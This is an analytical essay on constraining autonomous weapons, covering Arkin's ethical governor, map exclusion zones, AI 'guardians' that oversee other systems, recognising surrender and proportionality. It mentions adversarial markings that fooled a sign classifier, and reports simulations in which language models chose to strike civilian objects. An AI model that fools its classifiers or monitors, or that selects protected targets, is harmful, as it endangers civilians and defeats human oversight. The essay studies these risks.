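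The same line of code can be an internal rule or an external limit. The governor, for example, bans attacks near cultural landmarks such as cemeteries. If a planner has marked a cemetery on a map, the robot only has to measure a distance. If the robot must find cemeteries for itself, it has to tell gravestones from rubble in a camera image. So the test applies to each constraint together with its source of evidence, and one governor can contain both kinds.

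*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008) describes a sentry robot that watches the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas and can fire its machine gun automatically. The robot doesn't have to distinguish friend from foe, because its users presume that anyone who enters the zone is an enemy. It only has to detect that someone is there, so a measurement replaces a judgement about that person. The users' presumption may be wrong, for example about a defector or a lost farmer, and the robot cannot correct it.

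The two approaches differ more in whether a person or the machine applies a rule to a particular case than in when that happens. People write the governor's rules before the mission, but the machine applies them to particular buildings during it. A planner who draws a box that leaves out the hospital has already applied the rule, so the robot only has to measure positions. A supervisor who calls off an attack is also an external limit, but applies the rule during the mission. Timing still matters because a person who judges in advance may be working from old information.

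The two kinds of constraint also fail differently. An internal prohibition fails when the robot doesn't recognize what it is supposed to protect. A boundary still works when smoke blocks the robot's cameras, but it fails when the map or the robot's estimate of its position is wrong. Lin and colleagues raise this danger for robot aircraft near national borders, which are often unmarked on the ground. A robot can detect that it has lost its satellite signal, but it gets no such warning when the signal is forged or when its classifier is confidently wrong.

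This affects how engineers can check each constraint. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) notes that a system built on constraints can offer mathematical certainty that it will never reach a forbidden state. That certainty covers how the software reasons from its inputs. For example, researchers used a method that searches every state of a mathematical model to verify Ethan, a program that chooses among plans for an unmanned aircraft. They showed that Ethan selects a plan that breaks an ethical principle only if every other plan is worse. But *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) explains that the plans reached Ethan already labelled with the collisions they would cause. The proof does not check those labels, so it would hold even if all of them were wrong.

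For a boundary, engineers can measure the error in the inputs and allow for it. Suppose the robot's position estimate may be off by up to 50 feet, its bomb lands within 30 feet of the aim point, and the bomb damages buildings up to 500 feet away. If the robot aims only at points at least 580 feet inside the boundary, no building outside will be damaged. There is no comparable margin for recognising surrender. Requiring the robot to be more certain before it fires helps only if its certainty is accurate, and testers can check that only by showing it many realistic scenes.

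| Constraint | What the robot must establish | Who applies the rule to the case | How it fails | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only inside a box | Positions | A planner, beforehand | Wrong position or outdated map | Measure the position error and inspect the map |
| Attack only a certain radar signal | Frequency and pattern of the signal | A planner, beforehand, for a whole class of targets | A civilian transmitter sends a similar signal | Play known signals to the weapon and survey the area's transmitters |
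| Stop when a supervisor aborts | Whether a command has arrived | The supervisor, during the mission | The link breaks, or the supervisor notices too late | Exercises with real operators and jamming |
| Spare anything bearing a red cross | Whether the symbol is there | Partly the people who displayed the symbol, partly the robot | The symbol is hidden, faked or overlooked | Test images in many conditions |
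| Spare hospitals and people who surrender | What a building is for, or what a person means | The robot, during the mission | The robot misreads the scene | Realistic scenes on which experts agree |
| Cause no excessive civilian harm | Likely harm, and its weight against the advantage | The robot, using values that people set | Wrong forecast or wrong values | Experts may not agree on the right answer |

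The first three constraints are external limits and the last two are internal rules. The red cross falls between the two types. It is a visual pattern, so the robot doesn't have to work out what happens inside the building, but finding the pattern in a dusty image is still harder than comparing coordinates.

### Operational and functional morality

Lin and colleagues describe a similar division between operational and functional morality, and credit Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen for much of the discussion. A robot is operationally moral if its designers can foresee all the options it will face and program the right response to each. It doesn't evaluate consequences or decide which of two conflicting rules comes first, so the people who design and deploy it control its actions entirely. A functionally moral robot can itself assess and respond to moral considerations.

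Lin and colleagues think operational morality will not be enough for many robots, because robots are becoming more autonomous, will meet influences their designers didn't anticipate, and are too complex for engineers to predict how they will respond to new inputs. This is a reasonable argument for internal rules, but it assumes that robots will be used where such surprises occur. Supporters of external limits would keep a robot's surroundings simple enough for operational morality to suffice. Lin and colleagues expect military robots to work only in specific environments for the foreseeable future, and conclude that programming in the basic relevant rules will be enough at first.

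Arkin's governor doesn't fit neatly into either category. It evaluates situations that weren't described to it in advance, which is more than operational morality requires. But its designers settled every conflict between its rules beforehand by making prohibitions always override obligations.

### Moor's implicit and explicit agents

The philosopher James Moor offers a finer classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences, such as the robot camel jockeys in Qatar that reduced the exploitation of child riders. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design, such as a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about varied situations and can work out reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. Full ethical agents,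 such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

A weapon that cannot fire outside a box is an implicit agent in this scheme. Moor puts Asimov's fictional robots in the explicit category. Researchers who cite Moor disagree about where Arkin's governor belongs. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) gives an unmanned vehicle with the governor as an example of an implicit agent. Dennis and Fisher include the governor in a survey of explicit agents only.

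Dennis and Fisher disagree with Dyrkolbotn and colleagues because they apply different tests. Dennis and Fisher consider a system explicit if it reasons about ethical concepts, and they note that the governor can justify its decisions by citing its rules. For Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, a machine meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate it. Designers usually achieve this by removing unethical actions from the available choices, as the governor does when it replaces a forbidden attack with no attack. A machine counts as explicit only if an ethical theory predicts its behavior better than any rival theory does and nobody can guarantee that it will always choose an ethical action.

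Dyrkolbotn and colleagues illustrate this with a robot floor cleaner and a toddler at the top of the stairs. For an implicit agent, the manufacturer would have to guarantee that the robot never pushes the toddler, or else tell the parents to supervise it. An explicit agent would take the toddler into account and generally avoid the accident, but the manufacturer could promise only that it always considers the danger. Oddly, if engineers improved an explicit agent until they could guarantee its good behaviour, it would become implicit under this test.

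The governor fits Moor's description only in part. It represents its rules explicitly and can report them, as Dennis and Fisher say, but it has very little discretion. When its rules conflict, it doesn't work out a resolution, because Arkin and his colleagues have already decided which takes priority.

Moor thinks we would be "content with too little" if we settled for robots with only implicit ethics, and he mentions armed drones operating near civilians as a reason to want more. But he also says the most serious objection to robot ethics is probably that computers lack common sense and work poorly in open, unpredictable environments. That is a good reason to keep today's armed robots in closed environments, especially robots that have to interpret what they find.

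### Reasoning about ethics or conforming to it

Moor says that explicit agents act from ethics, "not merely according to ethics". The governor only acts according to ethics, because nothing in its software represents why patients deserve protection. If somebody replaced "hospital" with "bakery" throughout the software, the governor would protect bakeries in the same way. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, avoid the issue by calling a weapon ethical if it functions in accordance with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. By that definition, a weapon confined to an empty desert could be as ethical as one with a governor.

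If the robot doesn't bomb the hospital, a patient there is equally safe whether it reasoned, followed a rule or had no permission to fly there. But reasoning could protect people when the rules don't fit the situation, as with the cart of wounded soldiers that was missing from the robot's list.

But an ability to reason beyond the rules can also endanger the patient. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that breaks a traffic rule to greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident, and count this as a benefit of explicit agency. A weapon with the same freedom might calculate that bombing a hospital would end a battle sooner. The patient has good reason to prefer a machine that cannot reason this way. She may also object to any machine deciding her fate, however well it reasons, and neither a governor nor a boundary would resolve that objection.

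### The convoy mission with zones on the map

In Arkin's simulated convoy mission, the governor let the aircraft drop a GBU-12 bomb. Suppose that planners replace the governor with exclusion zones, areas where the aircraft may not place a weapon. Suppose also, using invented distances, that the hospital is 700 feet west of the convoy, the apartment building 700 feet north and the taxi 300 feet south. In the governor's weapon table, the bomb damages structures up to 500 feet away, harms combatants up to 1,000 feet away and harms civilians up to 2,000 feet away.

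If the planners draw a 500-foot zone around each building, the aircraft is allowed to drop the bomb directly on the convoy. That matches the governor's decision, and the people in the taxi may die in both cases. If the planners use the 2,000-foot radius, they rule the bomb out, because the bomb must land within 1,000 feet of the convoy to reach it, which is at most 700 + 1,000 = 1,700 feet from the hospital.

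The aircraft might still use a Hellfire missile, which harms civilians only within 20 feet. If the planners drew a separate, smaller zone for each weapon, the aircraft could fire a Hellfire at the convoy without endangering the taxi, but it would have only a 20% chance of success. If they drew one 2,000-foot zone for all weapons, the convoy would escape. The radius they choose can therefore make the planners more humane than the governor or more wasteful than necessary.

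Zones also don't adjust to the target's importance. If the convoy were about to launch missiles at a city, people could raise its military necessity to level 5, and the governor would then allow damage to the apartment building, though still not to the hospital. The zones would stay the same until a planner redrew them, which protects the residents but may leave the city open to the missiles.

In the funeral scenario, a zone around the cemetery would stop the attack, as the governor did. A planner can also use knowledge that no sensor on the aircraft could supply. If villagers say a burial will be held tomorrow in an open field, she can put a zone around the field, where the governor's rule about landmarks would not apply.

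The zones work worst when the hospital has moved. Suppose its staff have carried the patients to a school beside another stretch of road. The zone still protects the empty building, so enemy vehicles can shelter behind it, while the aircraft is free to bomb a convoy outside the school. A hospital is also left unprotected if the planners never knew about it. A governor that recognises a red cross on the school's roof could keep the bomb at a distance. But if it relies on the planners' map, it will make the same mistake.

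The governor can fail even when the map is correct. If smoke hides the red cross and the robot mistakes the hospital for an empty warehouse, the search for the least harmful impact point may move the bomb towards the hospital, away from the apartments and the taxi that the robot has recognised. The next table covers only the hospital, not the apartment building, whose 2,000-foot zone would also block the bomb.

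| Situation | 2,000-foot zone | Governor using its own cameras | Zone and governor together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital on the map, red cross visible | Blocks the bomb | Permits it if the hospital is over 500 feet from the impact | Bomb blocked |
| Hospital on the map, red cross hidden | Blocks the bomb | May permit damage to the hospital | Bomb blocked |
| Hospital not on the map, red cross visible | Permits the bomb anywhere | Permits it if the hospital is over 500 feet from the impact | Hospital avoids structural damage |
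| Hospital not on the map, red cross hidden | Permits the bomb anywhere | May permit damage to the hospital | May permit damage to the hospital |

### Minimal rules and AI guardians

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), Australian researchers Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz propose keeping only the simplest internal rules. They call Arkin's governor the most advanced prototype of "maximally-just" autonomy, which reasons about everything that is ethically permissible. They want "minimally-just" autonomy, or MinAI, which only tries to avoid what is clearly forbidden. People choose the target through the normal military process. The weapon carries a short list of hard-coded constraints covering protected symbols and places, signs of surrender (including electronic beacons) and people who are out of the fight. If it unexpectedly detects one of these in the target area, it can abandon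 the attack.

One example is a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train arrives. The bomb would only need to detect something protected that the strike's planners hadn't expected, without weighing the passengers against the bridge. The idea could also improve ordinary guided weapons, since a person still picks the target.

MinAI mixes internal rules and external limits, if the two are distinguished by what the robot has to work out. Checking a stored list of hospital coordinates requires only measurement, identifying a red cross requires pattern recognition, and identifying surrender requires interpreting behaviour. Galliott and Scholz accept that these tasks vary in difficulty. MinAI's main advantage over Arkin's design is that it leaves out proportionality and never decides that an attack is obligatory. It can only veto an attack that people have ordered. If it mistakes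 a shop sign for a red cross, the army usually loses a target, and if it overlooks a real red cross, the attack goes ahead as it would have without MinAI.

That second case undermines a stronger claim in the conference version of the proposal, Scholz and Galliott's *AI in Weapons*, that a MinAI weapon will never act to harm protected people or infrastructure. It will do so whenever both the weapon and the planners miss the sign. The veto could also make the planners less careful if they come to rely on it. Galliott and Scholz warn that operators' own moral skills may decay as they depend on more advanced systems, and the warning seems to apply to their own system.

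An enemy could also paint red crosses on its tanks. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is the crime of perfidy and that the Red Cross could help armies identify false emblems. They add that the weapon responds only to protected objects the planners didn't expect, so planners who already know about a fake cross can tell the weapon to ignore it. This is sensible, but it gives the difficult judgement back to people, and it doesn't help if the enemy paints the cross after the weapon has taken off.

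A subtler trick is to alter a real emblem so that software misreads it. In an experiment that Galliott and Scholz discuss, researchers added marks resembling wear and tear to stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a 45-mph speed sign. Another team repeated the test with software that first locates the sign in the scene, and it recognised the altered signs every time. Galliott and Scholz find it hard to imagine a trick that would work across varied lighting and distances, but they want more research. They would also publish the software and images so that anyone could test and harden them, although this would let an enemy practise against them too.

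The computer scientist Oren Etzioni and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni propose a more general arrangement in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*. Separate systems, which they call "AI Guardians", would check whether an operational AI has strayed too far from its programmers' guidelines and bring it back if it has. The Etzionis compare the guardians to the supervisors and accountants who oversee people's work, according to UW CSE's *We need AI guardians that adhere to human law and values* (2016). For weapons, Issues in Science and Technology's *Reining in Autonomous Weapons* (2021) gives two examples of what guardians might prevent: relying on a single source of information and attacking schools.

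Counting sources is a simple check once someone has defined what makes two sources independent. Recognising a school poses the same problem as recognising a hospital does for Arkin's governor. Making the guardian a separate system therefore doesn't turn an ethical judgement into an external limit. A separate guardian can still help if it uses different sensors and software, because it may detect what the weapon missed. If both rely on the same camera and classifier, the guardian will probably approve the weapon's mistakes. R Street's *Experts* reports Etzioni's view that there is no easy answer to the question of who guards the guardians, and that the best hope is an off-switch that gives people ultimate control over both systems.

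### Combining the approaches

Arkin's governor already partly combines internal rules with external limits, since the aircraft could attack only inside kill zones drawn by people. A fuller combination would start with external limits on area, time and targets, then add a veto on attacking protected things that the robot detects within those limits. The limits would keep the robot out of the scenes it is worst at interpreting, and the veto would give some protection to a hospital that the planners had overlooked. In the convoy mission, the hospital would be exposed only if it was missing from the map and the robot also failed to recognise it.

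How often that happens depends on whether the two failures are independent, and they may not be. A field clinic set up overnight in a cellar is unlikely to be on the map, and it may have no emblem on its roof either. The failures would be more closely linked if the governor's evidence also came from the planners' map.

Combining external limits with an internal veto also blocks every attack that either would block alone. This is intended, but an army that loses many lawful targets will be tempted to loosen one and rely on the other. A commander might draw a larger box because the robot can recognise hospitals, while the engineers accept a weaker recogniser because the commander is supposed to have checked the box for hospitals. To prevent this, the army would have to test the limits and the veto separately and require each to meet its own standard.

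## Whether a machine can apply the laws of war as rules

A veto inside the robot can protect an unmapped hospital only if the robot recognises that a rule about hospitals applies to the building in front of it. Arkin and his colleagues assumed the robot could do this so that they could test the rest of the governor. Critics doubt that it can, and some think better cameras wouldn't help, because applying the laws of war takes judgement that nobody can write down as rules.

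*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) explains the problem by comparing kinds of rules. A computer command such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right" gives an exact condition and an exact action, so anyone who understands it also knows how to apply it. By contrast, "Always treat people with respect" covers countless situations without describing any of them. Laws mostly fall between these extremes, and they may permit, forbid or require an action. Schieman, who works at the West Point military academy, agrees with Arkin that soldiers often break the law. But he points out that soldiers nearly always understand what it requires of them, while machines so far generally don't, though he doesn't claim that they never will.

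### The medic's knife and the white flag

Lin and colleagues ask how a robot that followed Asimov's First Law would know that a medic holding a knife over a fallen soldier is not about to harm him. The rule is clear, but even a robot that sees both people and the knife has to work out what the medic is doing, perhaps from an open medical bag or the patient's cut sleeve. A programmer could add an exception for anyone wearing a red cross, but emblems can be lost or faked.

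Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) is much more optimistic about recognition. It describes Seeing AI, software that helps people with impaired sight, and argues that a military version could report a tank's model and count the soldiers around it by their insignia. That is plausible, and computer vision has improved greatly since 2018. But the medic's case depends on what people are doing, which can't be determined from a list of the people and objects in a scene.

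Surrender raises the same problem. Under the First Additional Protocol, an attacker must spare anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, grants that a robot might identify an enemy soldier by fairly simple signs, such as a body-sized source of heat within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. It is much harder to tell whether the soldier has dropped the weapon, left cover and put his hands up.

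Sparrow gives two reasons why robots will struggle to recognise surrender. The first is that computers perceive badly in smoke, in changing light and on the move, which was truer in 2015 than it is now. The second, which holds up better today, is that the signals for surrender vary between countries and kinds of unit, so the robot has to recognise an intention behind the signal. Sparrow finds three intentions in a surrender. The soldier means to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands, he means the enemy to notice this, and he means to make it so obvious that failing to notice would be unreasonable. A white shirt on a washing line may look just like a white flag, but nobody hung it there with any of these intentions.

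The robot must also allow for false surrenders. Pretending to surrender in order to gain an advantage is perfidy, a war crime, and a robot that accepts every raised hand would encourage it. Troops could put their hands up whenever the robot came near and go back to fighting when it left. If they fired as soon as it broke off its attack, the robot could probably recognise the trick. But if the same troops raise their hands again an hour later, they may be repeating the trick, or they may have run out of ammunition and really be surrendering.

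A further complication, which Sparrow credits to a defence scientist, is that a robot probably can't take prisoners. If no soldiers are near enough to do so, troops who surrendered sincerely may be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time. Their enemy might then treat every surrender to a robot as suspect, which Sparrow thinks would be disastrous.

People fail to recognise surrender too, so whether a robot is good enough depends on the standard it must meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers attack 10 of every 100 enemies who try to surrender, that soldiers who made every reasonable effort would attack 3, and that a robot attacks 5. The robot passes if it only has to match what soldiers actually do, which is the standard Arkin defends, but fails if the army owes surrendering enemies the care it demands of its own troops. Sparrow also considers a standard of near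 perfection, on the grounds that a person who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked at all and that machines have no obvious upper limit on their performance. He does not choose between the standards, but in 2015 he expected that robots might be unable to meet even the lowest one for some time.

He also considers getting around the problem by having every unit carry a beacon that broadcasts an agreed surrender signal, which a robot could detect without interpreting anyone's behaviour. This might work for ships and tanks, but insurgents are unlikely to carry beacons. It would also solve the problem only if armies agreed that a beacon was the sole way to surrender to a robot, and then a soldier whose beacon had broken could not surrender to one.

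Recognising surrender is a problem for internal rules, and Sparrow's solution is largely an external limit. He prefers to confine robots to kinds of warfare where surrender is easy to recognise or hardly arises. A tank crew that wants to surrender typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Aircraft in combat have no widely agreed way to surrender to one another. In *Robots and respect*, he also accepts that robots could be ethical in some constrained roles, though probably not against infantry or insurgents in towns for the foreseeable future.

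Sparrow doesn't think that the problem is insoluble in principle. If people can recognise surrender, he says, a sophisticated enough machine could too.

### What a number for military advantage would mean

A robot that recognised everything around it would still need to judge proportionality. To do this by calculation, it would need three quantities. Let H be the civilian harm expected from an attack, A the military advantage anticipated, and k the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. The rule is then

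permit the attack only if H ≤ k × A

H is the easiest to estimate. If ten people are in a market and each has a 20% chance of dying in the attack, H is two expected deaths. The robot may miscount the people or misjudge the blast, but it is clear what H is meant to measure.

It is unclear whether a robot could judge the military advantage of an attack. If enemy reinforcements can cross a river by either of two bridges, destroying one achieves nothing, because they will use the other, while destroying both delays them by twelve hours. The advantage of bombing the first bridge therefore depends on whether the commander intends to bomb the second and is likely to succeed, which the robot cannot learn from a camera. The value of the delay also depends on the rest of the campaign. Twelve hours could save a retreating army, or make no difference if the reinforcements were going to arrive too late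 anyway.

Even a perfect forecast of the delay would not determine k. If A is twelve hours and H is two deaths, the attack passes only if an hour's delay can justify at least a sixth of a civilian death, and the law provides no such exchange rate. Measuring advantage by how many of the attacker's own soldiers the attack saves would make the units easier to compare, but k would then be the number of civilians an army may kill to save one of its soldiers. People disagree deeply about that number, and more data about the battlefield won't settle the disagreement.

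Nallur, who surveyed the field in 2020, concluded that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge proportionality. Arkin's prototype did not need to make this inference, because people gave each target a level of importance and filled in the table of acceptable damage beforehand. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but the values can go out of date. A missile launcher may warrant the highest level while it is preparing to fire at a city. Once it has fired its last missile, it matters much less, and a robot still using the old level would allow far too much civilian harm.

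Quillette suggests that the calculation typically follows from classifying the target. For example, a robot that sees an enemy ship can use an anti-ship missile. Matching the weapon to the target avoids some needless destruction. However, a tank belongs to the same class and calls for the same missile whether it is in an empty field or outside a full school, and only the attack near the school is likely to be disproportionate.

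A better reply is that the robot doesn't always need k. If the expected civilian harm, H, is zero, the attack can't be disproportionate, whatever the advantage. A cautious army could have its robots attack only in such cases and refer the others to a person. It would be unfair to demand a formula from a machine when human commanders have none. But a commander can explain why the second bridge mattered, and a lawyer or a court can ask whether a reasonable officer would have agreed. If a robot only looks up a number, the person who chose the number has to give that explanation.

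### Can anyone write the rules down?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that better technology couldn't remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) sets out their first argument as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
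2. People cannot codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

This argument counts against using the weapons only if whoever or whatever decides to kill in war must exercise moral judgement.

They rely on other philosophers for the second premise. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully somebody drew up a code of conduct, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy holds that good moral judgement responds to the details of each case and doesn't depend on general principles at all.

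The rule that a robot must not attack a wounded soldier who has stopped fighting illustrates McDowell's point. If a wounded soldier reaches for his radio, he may be directing artillery and therefore still fighting, so the programmer adds an exception for anyone using a radio. But he may be calling a medic, so the exception needs its own exception for medical calls. During that call, he may mention where the enemy is so that the medic can avoid them. Each correction is sensible, but none guarantees that the rule will give the right result in the next case.

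This shows that a complete list would be hard to write, but a machine might still make the right decisions even if no programmer writes one. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine could infer its own principles from a large set of examples. The programmer would supply a method of learning instead of the list, just as people can train software to recognise cats without defining a cat.

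The argument relies on two meanings of "codify". If it means writing principles that people can state and understand, the second premise is plausible, but learned systems make the first doubtful. If it means expressing something as steps a computer can carry out, the first premise is true, since a neural network also runs as a series of calculations, but McDowell's point about human codes of conduct then gives little support to the second. Purves and his colleagues also defend the second premise by citing the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that a computer's instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. Philosophical Disquisitions warns that such claims about what computers can never do have tended to fail.

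However, somebody must label the examples the network learns from, and experts may disagree about proportionality. People also can't read what the network has learned, so Arkin's governor could no longer report which rule stopped an attack, which is one of its main attractions.

Purves and his colleagues also consider Arkin's point that machines without moral judgement might still make fewer mistakes than soldiers. They grant that it has some force, then turn to another argument.

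### Killing for the right reasons

This second argument doesn't depend on how well the machine performs:

1. Whoever decides to kill somebody in war should act for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon in effect decides whom to kill, but it can't act for reasons at all, because it has no beliefs or attitudes about what counts as a reason.
3. Therefore there is a serious moral objection to letting it decide.

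Purves and his colleagues support the first premise with just war theory, which requires right intentions as well as right conduct, and with two examples. In the first, a racist enlists because he longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. The war is just, and he kills only lawful targets and obeys every order, but many people would still be uneasy about sending him. The second example, a sociopath who follows the rules but is unmoved by any moral reason, is closer to the machine. Some sociopaths get into armies despite screening, but few people would want a policy of recruiting them, and Purves and his colleagues think that deploying autonomous weapons resembles such a policy.

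They accept that other considerations can outweigh the objection, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept the odd consequence that the objection would apply to a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians, because it chooses whom to kill, but not to an ordinary landmine. The smarter mine might still be the better weapon overall, because it would spare civilians.

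In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Young (2022) replies that real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. He would prefer a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. He thinks that, judged on reasons alone, human troops are preferable only if they are ideal, and even then the lives that weapons might save could matter more.

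Young's reply is persuasive about the racist, whose hatred makes him dangerous as soon as nobody is watching. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks that killing a person without any reason of one's own is disrespectful in itself. But that objection is to what the machine is, and it would apply equally to a robot that followed the laws of war perfectly, so it gives no reason to doubt that a robot could follow them.

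### The engineer and the undecidable switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, try to prove that some moral choices are beyond any computer. They build on the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will hit one group of people or another depending on how a switch is set. In the easier versions, nobody could be sure of choosing rightly, because both outcomes are bad or a crucial fact is missing. In their last version, the outcomes are not both bad and no crucial fact is missing.

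Suppose a railway engineer with a criminal past, who says she has reformed, delivers software to control a railway switch, and a robot must decide whether to detain her. The robot should detain her if the software can ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and otherwise let her go. She hands over the complete program, which involves no randomness, so the robot has all the information that determines the right choice. But no algorithm can make that choice correctly for every program she might deliver.

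The proof starts from the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a checker existed. Somebody could use it to build a contrary program that takes any program as input and checks whether that program would stop if given its own code. If the checker's result is "stops", the contrary program runs forever, and if the result is "runs forever", it stops. When the contrary program is given its own code, it does the opposite of the checker's result, so a checker that is always correct cannot exist.

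Englert and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even if the engineer promises that her program always finishes quickly. Her software could be built around any program B whose halting is in question. When the software receives a signal of length n, it runs B for n steps and then finishes, sending the train towards the workers only if B has stopped by then. The software always finishes soon, but some signal will endanger the workers if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could always tell whether the software was safe could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

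In the military version of the problem, a drone inspects the software of self-driving convoys, some of which terrorists have reprogrammed to crash. The drone must destroy a convoy if and only if the convoy's software is malicious, but no drone can get every possible case right.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies to few real missions. A robot that applies the laws of war seldom has to predict everything a stranger's program might do. Predicting whether a bomb will land within 500 feet of a known hospital is an ordinary calculation. Judging whether a man is surrendering involves uncertainty, which differs from undecidability and can be reduced with better evidence. The theorem also covers every possible program, and Englert and colleagues say the troublesome cases may be rare and artificial. They add that it is surprisingly hard even to define what share of cases a checker could get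 right.

Real computers have limited memory, so a checker could in theory run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. The obstacle for real machines is therefore the time needed rather than strict impossibility, though the check is still impractical because a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. People face that obstacle too. Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard could decide correctly in every case, so their result doesn't favour soldiers over robots.

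The result is more relevant to checking the weapon's own software. No general method can determine, for every program a manufacturer might submit, whether it could ever fire at a forbidden target. Englert and colleagues recommend that the manufacturer supply a precise specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because engineers can write the software so that a proof exists. But the proof covers only what is in the specification, and nobody has a precise specification of "surrendering".

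### An empirical question

Erich Riesen argues in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that a weapon does not need moral judgement of its own. He says autonomous weapons extend the agency of the people who build and use them and are not moral agents themselves. In his view, people have already decided what counts as surrender and how much collateral damage is acceptable in various contexts. Whether hardware and software can carry out those decisions reliably is an empirical question that philosophers can't settle by reasoning alone.

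This seems right about most of the arguments above. McDowell's awkward cases will occur, but an army needs to know how often, and how badly the robot handles them compared with soldiers. Riesen also takes a modest position, arguing for continued research and development, and for using the weapons only if they follow the laws of war as well as systems with a human in the loop do on average.

His reply works less well where people have made no decision for the machine to carry out. For example, nobody decided beforehand what a robot should do about a wounded man who gives away a position while calling for a medic. The robot must either stop and ask a person, which needs a radio link, or extend earlier decisions to a new case. Extending them well takes something very like the judgement that Riesen says the robot doesn't need.

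### How well models follow written rules

Language models have made the question easier to test, because engineers can now give a machine rules in ordinary English. Google DeepMind did this in 2024 with AutoRT, a system in which a language model proposed tasks for robots in its offices. A "robot constitution", partly inspired by Asimov, prohibited injuring people and required the model to reject tasks that involved humans, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The ban on sharp objects avoids the problem of the medic's knife by keeping the robot away from knives.

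In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of undesirable situations generated from images of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. The benchmark measures how closely a model's verdicts on what a robot should do match people's. They also had models write constitutions from such data and then amend them to add nuance to crude rules. The highest agreement with people's verdicts, 84.3%, came from using a generated constitution rather than one written by people or none.

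This is evidence that machines can make some use of abstract rules. The models applied broad principles to situations that nobody had listed for them, and better-written rules improved the results. But at 84.3% agreement, about 157 verdicts in every 1,000 still differed from people's. The score doesn't show whether the rules, the models or the human verdicts were at fault in those cases. More recent models may well do better.

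*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* ran three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, through 90 simulated crises and counted the civilian objects they chose to strike. All three chose some. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. These models have since been superseded and were not built to select targets, so the figures are a poor guide to what a purpose-built weapon would do. But the results show that a model can be fluent in the language of the law and still choose targets that the law protects, and that the choice of model greatly affects how often this happens.

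Neither test comes close to answering Riesen's question. A household robot can usually refuse a doubtful task without causing much harm, but if a weapon refuses whenever it is unsure, the enemy will learn to confuse it. People at home don't try to fool the robot, whereas soldiers camouflage themselves, fake surrenders and hide among civilians. The targeting simulations described the situation in words, so the models did not have to recognise a hospital through smoke. In combat, a robot would make errors in recognition as well as in applying the rules. If it recognised 95% of surrenders and then applied the rule correctly to 95% of those, it would spare only about 90% of the people who surrendered.

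To test Arkin's claim, testers would have to compare machines with soldiers in scenes that include decoys and bad weather. For distinction, they would usually know the right answers, because they would have decided who in each scene was a civilian. For proportionality, they would have to ask experienced commanders and lawyers. If those experts agreed with one another in only 80% of the scenes, a machine that matched one of them in 80% would be doing about as well as another expert, and the testers could learn little more than that from the results.

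## Who is responsible, and who can override the constraint

If a robot spares nine out of ten people who surrender but attacks the tenth, a court or the victim's family will want to know who is to blame. Arkin tries to settle this before the robot leaves its base. Alongside the governor, he designed a responsibility advisor, a program that requires people to accept responsibility for a mission and controls who may overrule the robot's rules.

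### Signing for the mission

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a partly finished prototype that takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and a server checks these details.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
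3. The program explains in plain language each obligation that would require the robot to use lethal force, and the operator accepts them one by one. After each, it shows related cases from the news and the laws that applied to them.
4. The program shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts these too.
5. The operator types their name to take responsibility for the mission, and the program passes the rules to the governor.

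In Arkin's design, only an obligation can justify an attack, so obligations get the most attention. The explanations must cover why force is militarily necessary, how the robot decides someone is a combatant, and how it will judge a proportionate response. During training, operators learn the permanent prohibitions, which come from the laws of war. The governor's design requires two keys to change one of these prohibitions. The advisor's design also requires that operators be told of any change made after their training and accept its consequences in writing.

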